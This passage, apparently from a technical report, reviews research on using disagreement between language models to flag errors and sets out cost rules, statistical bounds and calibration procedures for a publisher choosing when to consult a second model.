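Vague labels can't be the only source of dissent, because leading models also differ on multiple-choice questions. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers to the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and to 448 questions from GPQA. Among models that were right more than 60% of the time, any two gave different answers on 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of those from GPQA. The range for Lenz's pairs was higher, from 24% to 51%. Lenz's middle verdicts may explain part of that difference, though the models and questions differ too.

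The comparison also partly avoids the problem of single runs. All the models received fixed prompts, and the program chose the most probable token at each step instead of sampling, so random variation should account for little of the dissent. Yang and Wang conclude that models with similar accuracy contain different knowledge.

Such differences can matter even when nobody compares the models claim by claim. In a reanalysis of a school reading trial, Yang and Wang had eight models score the pupils' essays in place of the human graders. All eight sets of scores showed that the programme helped, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the human scores. A researcher who used only one model would see no sign that another would have given a very different estimate.

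This work measures dissent without relating it to confidence, so it doesn't test a threshold. It does suggest a cleaner version of Lenz's experiment, in which several models would answer questions with known answers and state their confidence each time. The same threshold could then be scored against both error and dissent, and ambiguous verdict labels could not be mistaken for either.

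## Measuring disagreement by consulting a second model

In Lenz Research's test, Claude's confidence was a fair guide to disagreement, while Gemini's was almost useless. The publisher can avoid relying on either model's confidence by consulting a second model. Researchers have tried comparing answers from several models, and calculating the probability that a second model assigns to the first model's answer.

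In both cases, the researchers used disagreement to predict errors, so their AUROCs measure how well disagreement separates wrong answers from right ones, not how well confidence predicts disagreement.

### Variation within a model and divergence between models

Hamidieh and colleagues start with a similarity score for two answers, which is 1 if they mean the same and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. Let S_self be the average similarity between two answers from the first model, and S_cross the average similarity between one of its answers and an answer from another model. Hamidieh and colleagues then define three quantities:

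- within-model variation = 1 − S_self
- between-model divergence = S_self − S_cross
- total uncertainty = variation + divergence = 1 − S_cross

Suppose the first model gives nearly the same answer every time, so that S_self is 0.95, while the other models mostly answer differently, so that S_cross is 0.40. The variation is 0.05, the divergence is 0.55 and the total is 0.60. A publisher who only asked the first model repeatedly would accept the answer, but the high total is a clear reason to doubt it.

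S_self cancels in the sum, so total uncertainty is the average dissimilarity between the first model's answers and the other models' answers. A model with an S_self of 0.50 and an S_cross of 0.40 also has a total uncertainty of 0.60, but most of it comes from the model's own variation. Asking the same model again would reveal the problem in the second case but not in the first.

Divergence can be negative. If the first model answers X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time, and every other model always answers X, then S_self is 0.52 and S_cross is 0.60. The divergence is −0.08 because the first model's answers match the other models' answers more often than they match one another.

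Many papers call variation aleatoric uncertainty and divergence epistemic uncertainty. Ideally, epistemic uncertainty would be measured by comparing the first model with a perfect one. Since no perfect model exists, Hamidieh and colleagues use the average over several real models, which fails if those models all share the first model's error. *CoE* (2026) defines epistemic uncertainty differently. It groups answers by meaning and measures how far each model's distribution over the groups is from the panel's average. This measure has the same weakness, because a shared error shifts the average too.

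### Five small models on ten tasks

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, made by Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Each model answered the first 100 prompts of ten tasks, which included trivia, maths, translation and summaries. A larger model marked the answers against reference answers. The researchers calculated variation from ten answers by one model, and total uncertainty from two answers by each of the five, so that both measures used the same number of answers.

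They first pooled all the tasks and looked at the 5% of answers with the least variation, which a threshold on sample agreement would accept first. The other models diverged more from the wrong answers in this group than from the right ones. The difference was smaller among answers with more variation.

When the researchers separated the tasks, they found the same pattern in each one among the third of answers with the least variation. Separating the tasks matters because pooling them could produce the pattern by itself. Models tend to translate a sentence in similar words and are usually right, while their summaries differ more and are often marked wrong, so divergence in the pooled data might only show which task an answer came from. The researchers present the results for each task as plots, so it is hard to say how many confident errors a threshold on divergence would catch.

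The table gives each task's AUROC for detecting errors, averaged over the five models. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, shows how many of its 100 answers an average model got wrong.

| Task | Variation alone | Total uncertainty | Gain | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.582 | 0.733 | 0.15 | 37 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.659 | 0.800 | 0.14 | 5 |
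| WMT16 (German to English) | 0.742 | 0.867 | 0.13 | 6 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.603 | 0.707 | 0.10 | 77 |
| NQ-open (search queries) | 0.676 | 0.727 | 0.05 | 50 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.817 | 0.04 | 42 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.716 | 0.753 | 0.04 | 48 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.03 | 47 |
| QASPER (questions on scientific papers) | 0.610 | 0.642 | 0.03 | 63 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.557 | 0.02 | 26 |

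Total uncertainty did better on every task, but two of the three largest gains are weakly supported. On CoQA and WMT16, each model gave only three to nine wrong answers, so moving one of them in the ranking could change an AUROC considerably. The gain on HotpotQA is more convincing because it comes from many more errors and appears in all five models.

The averages also don't show that Llama 3.1 8B benefited little. Total uncertainty was a worse guide than variation on five of its ten tasks. Switching from variation to total uncertainty lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626 on GSM8K and from 0.808 to 0.713 on NQ-open. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, so weaker models may have contradicted its correct answers there. That explanation doesn't work for NQ-open, where two of the other models were more accurate.

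Hamidieh and colleagues also compared total uncertainty, which consults other models, with 15 scores that use only one model. Mistral 7B was the first model. Total uncertainty had the best average over eight tasks, at 0.718, and the next best score averaged 0.639. But a single-model score did better on four of the tasks. The largest of these gaps was on GSM8K, where a method that checks an answer against the model's other samples reached 0.77, compared with 0.61 for total uncertainty.

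The strongest evidence that other models add something new comes from a test on TriviaQA. Variation among 20 answers from the same model had an average AUROC of 0.77, about the same as with ten. Total uncertainty reached 0.89 with five answers, one from each of five models. That is higher than the figure for total uncertainty in the table, for reasons that aren't clear, so only the comparison within this test is safe to use.

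Results also depend on how the program compares answers. The main experiments represented each answer as a vector and measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction. This measure can rate "1941" and "1942" as similar even though they contradict each other. When the researchers instead used a model that judges whether one answer implies the other, the average gain on TriviaQA rose from 0.04 to 0.09.

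Two commercial models also answered SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Using total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though 0.58 is still not much above chance. On the same benchmark, Wang and Stengel-Eskin got 0.750 with GPT-4.1 by measuring only the agreement among its own samples, so the choice of model and the way of comparing answers may matter as much as adding a second model.

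### Having a second model read the answer

The second method needs no answer from the second model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give the second model the question followed by the first model's answer. The program then reads the probability that the second model assigns to each token of that answer. If p₂(yₜ) is the probability of the t-th token, given the question and the earlier tokens, then

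cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p₂(yₜ))

This is the reciprocal of the length-normalized probability, computed with the second model's probabilities. It is 1 if the second model was certain to produce the same text, and it rises as the text becomes less probable.

Suppose the first model answers that Upton Sinclair wrote *Babbitt*, and the second model gives the three tokens of the name probabilities of 0.05, 0.98 and 0.95, for a perplexity of 2.78. If the first model instead answers "Sinclair Lewis" and the probabilities are 0.80, 0.99 and 0.98, the perplexity is 1.09. A threshold between the two would flag only the wrong answer, however confident the first model was. As with the length-normalized probability, a low-probability token counts for less in a longer answer. With nine more tokens at 0.99, the perplexity for "Upton Sinclair" falls to 1.30.

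The same calculation gives cross-model entropy, the spread of the second model's probabilities at each token, averaged across tokens. It measures how uncertain the second model is about the next token, regardless of the probability it gives the token the first model chose.

Gorbett and Jana tested seven open models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, in 14 or 15 pairs for each set of questions. On MMLU, the average AUROC for detecting the first model's errors was 0.73 for cross-model perplexity and 0.59 for the entropy of the first model's own probabilities. Cross-model perplexity did better in 12 of the 15 pairs.

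The researchers also tried having the second model answer the question and checking whether the two answers matched. The table compares all four scores on the pairs in which the second model was more accurate by more than five percentage points.

| Questions | First model's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy | Comparing the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.586 | 0.749 | 0.628 | 0.756 |
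| TriviaQA, with a source text | 0.719 | 0.679 | 0.759 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA, without one | 0.774 | 0.761 | 0.737 | 0.789 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.898 |

Comparing the answers worked best on all four. Gorbett and Jana argue for the other two scores because reading a text takes much less computation than writing one. The saving is significant for long solutions to maths problems, but the loss of accuracy is also greatest there. For a claim with a one-word verdict, the publisher saves almost no computation. To use either score, the publisher also needs an open-weight model, or a provider that returns probabilities for a text the model didn't write.

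Asking the second model whether the first answer was correct worked badly. The probability of "Yes" had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53 on MMLU and both versions of TriviaQA, and 0.60 on GSM8K. Small models may accept an answer in the prompt too readily, as Wang and Stengel-Eskin suspected. The publisher should therefore give the second model the claim without the first model's verdict.

The advantage on MMLU depends heavily on one model, OLMo 3 7B. Six of the MMLU pairs combined models of similar size from different developers, and cross-model perplexity averaged 0.74 on them, compared with 0.64 for the first model's own entropy. But that advantage came from the two pairs in which the first model was OLMo 3 7B, whose own entropy was at chance. In the other four, the first model's entropy was slightly better on average (0.70 against 0.69).

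On TriviaQA, the first model's own entropy beat cross-model perplexity in 11 of the 12 comparisons between models of similar size. The worst case for cross-model perplexity was Mistral 7B with Qwen2.5 7B as the second model. With a source text, Mistral's entropy had an AUROC of 0.847 and cross-model perplexity 0.421. An AUROC below 0.5 means that Qwen tended to give lower probabilities to Mistral's right answers than to its wrong ones.

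Gorbett and Jana suggest that Mistral and Qwen had similar gaps in their knowledge. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the perplexity that Mistral assigned to its own answers did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.301, while Qwen's entropy on the same answers reached 0.766. The wording of the answers may also matter, since Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that perplexity can penalize an unfamiliar phrase even when the fact behind it is right. Perplexity did poorly again when Qwen read OLMo's answers, with an AUROC of 0.466, but comparing the two models' answers gave 0.849, so Qwen's answers contained useful evidence about OLMo's errors that the perplexity score did not capture.

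The study also offers rough evidence on whether confidence predicts dissent. When OLMo answered MMLU questions and Llama 3 8B read the answers, Llama's average perplexity was 154 times as high where only OLMo was wrong as where both models were right. OLMo's own entropy was about the same in both cases, so it didn't predict Llama's disagreement. In another pair, on TriviaQA, the first model's entropy was 1.6 times as high where only that model was wrong as where both were right. These are averages, which a few extreme values can dominate, and Gorbett and Jana didn't calculate an AUROC for predicting dissent.

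### When disagreement is a poor guide to error

Disagreement predicts errors poorly when a question has many good answers. For example, two models can write different summaries of the same article without either being wrong. In Hamidieh and colleagues' test, divergence alone had an average AUROC of 0.527 on XSum, a summarization dataset, compared with 0.774 on CoQA, where answers are short and usually only one is correct. Lenz's middle verdicts raised the same problem.

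To find out what else matters, Hamidieh and colleagues described each task with two measures. Redundancy is the overlap between the sets of questions that two models answer correctly. If S₁ and S₂ are those sets, it is

redundancy = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|

averaged over all pairs of models. Complementarity is the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly, minus the accuracy of the best single model. It measures how much the publisher could gain if it always knew which model to believe.

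The researchers found that disagreement was more useful when models knew the same things. Across tasks, the AUROC of divergence rose with redundancy (correlation 0.72) and fell with complementarity (−0.72), though with only about ten tasks, the true correlations could be much weaker. A plausible explanation is that a second model with different knowledge often contradicts correct answers because it doesn't know them. This seldom happens when the models know the same things, and when both are wrong they may still give different answers.

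This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that correlated errors make disagreement less informative. The two fit together once c, the chance that two wrong answers match, enters the calculation. Take the two models that are each right on 80% of claims, and let the publisher flag every claim on which they differ. The flag then has the following AUROC for detecting the first model's errors:

| Chance that two wrong answers match | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
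|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The correlated pair has higher redundancy (0.88 against 0.67). This helps if two wrong answers never match, which may be almost true of translations, but hurts if they usually match. True-or-false claims are in the bottom row, so for them the publisher should prefer a second model that fails on different claims.

Disagreement is also a weaker sign that the first model is wrong when the second model is less accurate. Suppose the first model is right on 90% of claims and the second on only 60%, their errors are independent, and c is 0.6. The second model contradicts 76% of the first model's errors, but it also contradicts 40% of its correct answers, so only 17% of the disagreements involve an error by the first model. If the second model were also right on 90% of claims, the share would be 51%.

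If the second model is much more accurate than the first, disagreement predicts error well because the second model's answers are nearly an answer key. Disagreement between a small Llama model, which solved 37% of the GSM8K problems, and Qwen2.5 7B, which solved 90%, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.985. A publisher with access to both models would do better to use Qwen's answers. In all of Gorbett and Jana's pairs, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so their result partly reflects the second model's greater accuracy and not only the fact that it is a different model.

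### Near-identical models

A second model that is nearly the same as the first will repeat most of its mistakes. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested an extreme case of this with two copies of one model that differ only in quantization. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which slightly changes its behaviour. An 8-bit copy answered 8,398 multiple-choice questions, and a copy with fewer bits read the same questions. The disagreement score was the total probability the second copy gave to options other than the first copy's answer.

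| Score | AUROC, Qwen3-0.6B | AUROC, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy's answer | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement with a 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Disagreement with itself after moving the options | 0.732 | 0.809 |

Disagreement with the second copy was no better at finding errors than entropy, which takes no extra computation. Combining disagreement with the first copy's confidence scores raised the AUROC over entropy by only 0.009 for the smaller model and 0.003 for the larger one. Random noise in the weights was about as informative as quantization, so the reduced precision offered no particular advantage. With a 3-bit copy, whose accuracy was close to chance, one measure of disagreement had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance, because that copy differed most from the first copy's confident answers.

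These experiments also come closest to measuring whether confidence predicts disagreement. For the smaller model, the rank correlation between the first copy's entropy and its disagreement with the 6-bit copy was 0.83. So confidence can predict disagreement well when the second model is almost the same as the first, but then the disagreement adds hardly any information. A publisher needs a second model whose disagreements cannot already be predicted from the first model's confidence.

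A better use of the extra call was to ask the 8-bit copy again with each option moved by one place. This raised the AUROC by 0.05 for the smaller model and 0.04 for the larger one. In the smaller model, the reordering signal had a correlation of only 0.47 with entropy, so it added more new information. Khan and T used two very small models and simulated the quantization, and reordering only works for multiple-choice questions. Still, changing the prompt to the same model can be more useful than sending the original prompt to a near-copy.

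Hamidieh and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the other companies' models with noisy copies of the first model. Total uncertainty sometimes improved on variation, but by less than with separately trained models.

### Choosing the second model

The simplest advice is to use a second model from another company. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says her team tried several more complex ways of choosing models, and using one from another company worked best. However, the models in Kohli's panel shared errors almost as often across companies as within them. These findings are compatible. A model from another company is clearly better than an altered copy of the first, but among separately trained models, knowing the company helps little in predicting which ones will fail together.

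The second model doesn't have to be larger. With Mistral 7B as the first model, adding one model less than half its size improved the AUROC. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which Xue and colleagues also found useful information in a weaker second model. Gorbett and Jana did not test weaker models. In their experiments, the best choice of second model depended on the questions. On MMLU, how far the second model led in accuracy made no clear difference to cross-model perplexity. On TriviaQA with a source text, a bigger lead helped (rank correlation 0.63).

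More models help too, but with diminishing returns. In Hamidieh and colleagues' test, one additional model improved on variation alone, and the largest gain after that usually came from adding a second. Each model contributed the same number of answers, so part of the improvement may come from having more answers in total.

Most of these results come from models far smaller or older than those a publisher would use in late 2026, and larger models' errors seem harder to detect. As Hamidieh and colleagues increased the size of the first model on TriviaQA, the AUROCs for both variation and total uncertainty tended to fall. Total uncertainty stayed ahead of variation, even when models of 7 to 9 billion parameters checked a 32-billion-parameter model.

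Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models offers some evidence on newer systems, although it didn't test either method. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 12 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on six of those. If GPT-4.1 missed about half of the 46, as it did in Ding's other GPQA tests, then Opus gave a different answer on roughly three quarters of the questions GPT-4.1 got wrong. Opus would then be a useful check on GPT-4.1, whose own samples often agree when it is wrong.

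When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, the error would have gone unnoticed. On these questions, GPT-4.1's average sample agreement was 0.84 to 0.93 and the Claude models' was 0.70 to 0.87. A few of these errors may be faults in the answer key, since on at least one question all four models chose the same option and the key gave another. Opus's six matches out of 12 could also be chance, although chance would produce about three. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched GPT-4.1's wrong answers clearly more often than chance, so a publisher who pairs GPT-4.1 with either of them should expect the comparison to miss some confident errors.

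## Choosing a threshold and deciding when to consult another model

To choose a threshold, the publisher needs to know how often the second model disagrees with the first at each level of the first model's confidence. Measuring this doesn't require an answer key, because the publisher only has to check whether the two answers differ.

### Fitting a threshold to dissent

The procedure has five steps:

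1. Collect several hundred claims like those the system will handle.
2. Put every claim to both models, with the prompts and settings planned for normal use. Record the first model's confidence and whether the second model's answer differs.
3. Group the claims by confidence and calculate the dissent rate in each group.
4. Choose the threshold with the lowest total cost of calls and missed dissents.
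5. Apply that threshold, unchanged, to fresh claims and count the missed dissents again.

Logs from a cascade that is already running can't replace step 2, because they contain the second model's answers only for claims on which the first model's confidence fell below the threshold.

Some researchers set thresholds with much less care. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) takes 15 examples per dataset and sets the threshold at the average entropy of those the small model answered correctly. Any correct answer with entropy above that average then goes to the larger model, whatever the call costs. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a more common method, which tries every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 on held-out questions and keeps the one with the fewest abstention errors. This method counts a needless abstention as much as a wrong answer unless the publisher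 weights the two differently.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) offers some reassurance about step 5. It split test sets in half at random and set a threshold on one half to withhold a chosen share of answers. The share withheld on the other half differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. But a threshold can flag the planned number of claims and still miss most of the dissent, so the publisher has to check both how many claims it flags and how much of the dissent it catches.

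### Why a threshold doesn't transfer

The same stated confidence means different things from different models. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models guessed who wrote a text and stated their confidence. Wrong names given with at least 80% confidence made up 0.3% of all answers from Claude Fable 5.2 and 5.1% of those from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A cut-off of 80% would let through 17 times as many wrong names from DeepSeek as from Claude.

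*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) likewise found that the same threshold led to very different numbers of document searches across model families. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) had to set the limit on its entropy-based score at 32 for three small models, 39 for a larger one, and between 10 and 30 for models that write at length. It warns that a new model may need a different limit, and proposes re-estimating the limit from a small sample each time.

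The right threshold also depends on the prompt and the task. Rewording a request for confidence can move answers across a threshold, and dissent is more common on some subjects than others. An update to either model is a reason to repeat the whole procedure, since a new version of the second model can change the dissent rate even if the first model's confidence scores stay the same.

### The cost rule

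Let d be the dissent rate at a given confidence, L the cost of missing a dissent and c the price of a call to the second model. Accepting the answer costs d × L on average, while consulting costs c. Consulting is therefore cheaper when

d × L > c, or d > c / L

If a call to another model costs $0.02 and a missed dissent costs $1, the call saves money on average wherever the dissent rate is above 2%. The table applies this rule to an invented sample of 1,000 claims.

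| First model's confidence | Claims | Dissents | Dissent rate | Cost of accepting | Cost of consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or above | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | $2 | $8 |
| 0.95–0.98 | 200 | 8 | 4% | $8 | $4 |
| 0.90–0.94 | 200 | 30 | 15% | $30 | $4 |
| Below 0.90 | 200 | 80 | 40% | $80 | $4 |

Accepting only the top row is the cheapest policy, at $14 in total. Consulting on every claim costs $20, and using the publisher's original threshold of 0.9 costs $44.

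The rule applies to the dissent rate at each confidence level, not to the average above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the total cost would be $18, because the accepted answers include a group that is worth checking. The average dissent rate looks good enough, at 1.7% (10 of the 600 accepted answers), because the answers in the top row are very safe.

L is the hardest figure to set. A dissent matters mainly when it exposes a mistake, so L is roughly the cost of a published error times the chance that the first model is the one that's wrong when the two disagree. In an earlier example, that chance was 17% when the second model was much weaker than the first and 51% when the two were equally accurate. If an error costs $1, the break-even dissent rate is about 12% with the weaker model and 4% with the equal one. A weaker second model is therefore worth calling less often, even though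 it dissents more.

### When no threshold is low enough

On real claims, the dissent rate may not fall below 2% at any confidence level. In Lenz Research's test, Grok contradicted at least 21% of the answers Gemini gave with a confidence of 9 or 10. At $0.02 a call, accepting all those answers without consulting Grok would make sense only if a missed dissent cost less than about 10 cents. Even when all five models gave a confidence of 10 out of 10, at least one dissented on 9% of those claims.

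At these prices, the publisher should consult another model on every claim, regardless of the confidence score. Always consulting may be a reasonable policy. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* compared searching for documents only when confidence was low with searching every time, across 18 combinations of model and dataset. Only three differences were statistically significant, two in favour of the confidence rule and one against it. Anyone building a router should first check whether it beats always asking.

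Raising the threshold also helps little when models confidently contradict each other. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models which conditions an automated verifier could check. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases (chance-corrected agreement of 0.99) but gave confident, opposite answers on borderline ones. Each model leaned consistently in its own direction. The instructions forbade hedging, which probably made their answers more confident. For claims like these, it would be better to identify borderline cases by their content and consult another model on all of them.

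The publisher could also count only serious disagreements, such as verdicts two or more categories apart. None of Lenz's 126 claims with five scores of 10 had one. The publisher would need a statistical test to judge whether zero out of 126 is enough evidence that the true rate is below 2%.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the publisher takes n accepted answers, puts them to the second model anyway and finds no dissent. If the true miss rate were r, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%:

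(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For Lenz's 126 claims the bound is 2.4%, slightly too high to show that the rate is below 2%. To show that, the publisher needs about 150 cases without a dissent, which cost $3 in calls. It needs about 240 cases if one dissent turns up, and about 315 if two do. With only 15 cases and no dissents, the true rate could still be as high as 18%.

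The bound holds for a threshold fixed in advance. A publisher who tries a hundred thresholds and keeps the one that looks best will probably pick one that did well in the sample by chance. Wang and colleagues, discussed above, accounted for this when they routed maths questions from a local model to Qwen3.7-Flash, dividing the permitted 5% chance of a mistake among the 102 thresholds they tested. For a clean sample, this correction raises the bound from 3/n to about 7.6/n, so the publisher would need about 380 cases instead of 150.

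They also bounded the share of all questions that the local model answers wrongly and the stronger model would answer correctly. This quantity is narrower than dissent and close to what the publisher wants to avoid, but unlike dissent, it can't be measured without an answer key.

Conformal methods give a different kind of guarantee. They assume that the next claim is drawn in the same way as the n calibration claims. If k of those claims would have been accepted despite dissent, a simple version allows a threshold when

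(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the largest acceptable share of all claims that are both accepted and disputed. With 500 claims and α at 2%, up to nine misses are allowed. The binomial method behind the 3/n rule would allow only four at 95% confidence. The conformal rule is looser because its guarantee holds on average over all the calibration samples the publisher might have drawn. A publisher with an unlucky sample could have a miss rate well above 2%.

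### A guarantee of agreement with people

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) provides a guarantee that holds for the particular sample with a chosen probability. In the paper, models judge which of two texts people would prefer. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement with the human majority on the comparisons the system accepts, and the method chooses a confidence threshold for each model to meet that target.

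The method begins with a very strict threshold and calculates an upper bound on the rate of disagreement with people among the accepted cases. If the bound is below the permitted rate, the method tries a slightly lower threshold, and it stops at the first failure. It can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes. A single test limits the chance of that mistake, so the permitted chance doesn't have to be divided among the candidates. The starting threshold must still accept enough cases to produce a low bound. At the 90% confidence level that Jung and colleagues used, five accepted cases with no disagreement give an upper bound of 37%.

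Each model's confidence was the average of its probabilities over five prompts, each with examples of a different person's preferences. On one set of comparisons, this method gave GPT-4 Turbo an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.642 for ordinary token probability, and more than halved its expected calibration error (ECE). Each comparison went first to Mistral 7B, then to GPT-3.5 Turbo and finally to GPT-4 Turbo, moving on only if the current model's confidence was too low. If GPT-4 Turbo's confidence was also too low, the system gave no verdict.

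They fitted the thresholds on 500 cases and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. The target was 90% agreement on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of online posts, and 85% on ChatArena, a dataset of chatbot replies.

| Method | TL;DR: cases judged | TL;DR: runs that met the target | ChatArena: cases judged | ChatArena: runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
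| GPT-4, lowest threshold that met the target in calibration | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Thresholds fitted without a margin for error (the middle row) met the target in only about half of the runs, as expected when an estimate is about equally likely to be too high or too low. The tested thresholds met it in about 91% of runs, in line with the method's 90% guarantee, with about as many cases judged.

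The savings are less clear. With one prompt per model instead of five, the ChatArena cascade cost 65.5% as much as having GPT-4 judge everything, but it left 39% of comparisons without a verdict. If people have to judge those, their time could easily cost more than the cascade saves. With five prompts, the cascade cost almost three times as much as one GPT-4 call per comparison.

The mathematics doesn't require the labels to come from people. The publisher could replace the human majority with the second model's answer and get a guarantee about disagreement between the two models, at a cost of $10 for 500 calibration labels. That guarantee would cover only agreement with the second model, not errors that both models share.

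The guarantee also depends on future cases resembling the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating on replies from some chatbots and testing on replies from others. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time, though it judged slightly fewer cases. Switching chatbots is a fairly mild change, since the conversations came from the same collection and the judges stayed the same. A publisher's claims change with the news, so a guarantee calibrated on last spring's claims may not hold for claims made during an election campaign.

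### The dispute over the middle band

If the publisher can't afford to consult on everything, it might seem obvious to consult on the least confident answers. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, propose consulting on the middle ones instead. Their method measures how much ten answers from the first model differ:

1. If they hardly differ, it accepts the answer.
2. If they differ a great deal, it treats the answer as wrong.
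3. In between, it draws ten answers from a second model and decides by how well the two sets match.

The reasoning is that answers at one extreme are probably right and those at the other are probably wrong, though Xue and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed. They tested 20 pairs of models on three sets of factual questions. The table gives results with Llama 3 70B as the second model, averaged over the other models.

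| Questions | Calls needed for 70% of the gain | For 95% of the gain | Full gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 48.5% | 86.5% | 0.10 |
| TriviaQA | 43.0% | 78.5% | 0.10 |
| Natural Questions | 39.5% | 72.0% | 0.07 |

The method can therefore skip 13.5% to 28% of the calls and keep 95% of the improvement. Xue and colleagues describe this as high performance at very low cost, which seems generous. If each call contributed equally, 48.5% of the calls would give 48.5% of the gain, so choosing the middle band is better than choosing at random, but not dramatically better.

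The publisher also needs ten answers from the first model before deciding whether to consult the second. If an answer from either model costs $0.02, the publisher would spend $0.20 to decide whether to make a $0.02 call. The band makes more sense when the second model is far more expensive, or when the publisher needs the repeated answers anyway.

Hamidieh and colleagues object that the rule never checks the confident errors, where they found a second model's divergence most informative. Their objection is sound, but it doesn't establish how many such errors there are. If only a few of the most consistent answers are wrong, most calls to a second model on those answers will find no error, however well divergence separates right from wrong. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, the last 13.5% to 28% of calls contributed only 5% of the gain. Hamidieh and colleagues' own figures also suggest modest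 benefits in practice. When they withheld the most uncertain 20% of answers, adding divergence to the first model's variation raised accuracy on the rest by at most three percentage points, and lowered it on two of ten tasks.

Confident errors are probably a bigger problem now than in Xue and colleagues' data, which came from models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, because repeated errors tend to make up a larger share of a bigger model's mistakes. On Ding's science questions, a band that skipped every answer on which at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed would miss most of the model's errors.

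The cost rule can settle where the band should lie. Suppose an editor can settle any disputed claim for $0.50. The publisher then has three choices:

- Accept the answer, at an average cost of d × $1.
- Consult the second model and send any dispute to the editor, for $0.02 + d × $0.50.
- Send the claim straight to the editor, for $0.50.

Consulting is cheapest when the dissent rate is between 4% and 96%. This is a middle band, as Xue and colleagues suppose, but its edges depend on prices and dissent rates, and when calls are cheap it covers nearly the whole range. Confident answers fall inside the band if their dissent rate is 20%.

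When the second model was weaker than the first, Xue and colleagues got the best detection from an intermediate number of calls to it. Calling it more often than that made detection worse.

The method also has several thresholds to fit. Xue and colleagues prove that thresholds fitted on a validation set will do nearly as well on new questions if the set is large enough. But with 20 candidates for each of two thresholds and 100 wrong answers, their formula allows the AUROC to fall by as much as 0.49, which is too much for the guarantee to be useful. Limiting the possible drop to 0.05 would require nearly 10,000 right answers and as many wrong ones. In the experiments, though, thresholds fitted on 400 questions worked almost as well on different questions from the same dataset.

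### Random audits

The publisher can also consult on a random share of its high-confidence answers, but to catch dissent, checking all or none of them is cheaper. Each call saves d × L − c on average, so the publisher should check every answer at a given confidence if that amount is positive and none if it is negative.

Without the audit, the publisher never sees dissent on accepted answers and can't notice when the rate changes. In the invented sample, auditing a tenth of the top row takes 40 calls, costs $0.80, and would catch only 0.2 dissents on average. But if a model update raised the dissent rate from 0.5% to 10%, those 40 calls would find at least two dissents 92% of the time. At the old rate, that would happen only 2% of the time, so two dissents would be a good reason to refit the threshold.

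An audit that finds no dissent also adds to the evidence for the guarantee. After four such batches, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.9% on the miss rate, provided that neither the models nor the claims have changed.

The audited claims must be chosen at random from the high-confidence group. If an editor picks claims that look suspicious, they may find more errors, but the publisher can't use the results to estimate the error rate in the rest of the group.

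### Routing on two signals

The publisher can't learn from a single score why an answer is doubtful. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, combine two scores in a method called PCC. Certainty is the gap between the probabilities of a "true" and a "false" verdict. To measure consistency, the model writes some explanations assuming the claim is true and others assuming it's false, and a small language model estimates how often they contradict each other. For the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, a well-informed model will mention Canberra under both assumptions.

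| Certainty | Consistency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answer without searching |
| High | Low | Search for evidence on the points where the explanations conflict |
| Low | High | Identify the missing information and search for it |
| Low | Low | Search repeatedly, reviewing the evidence after each round |

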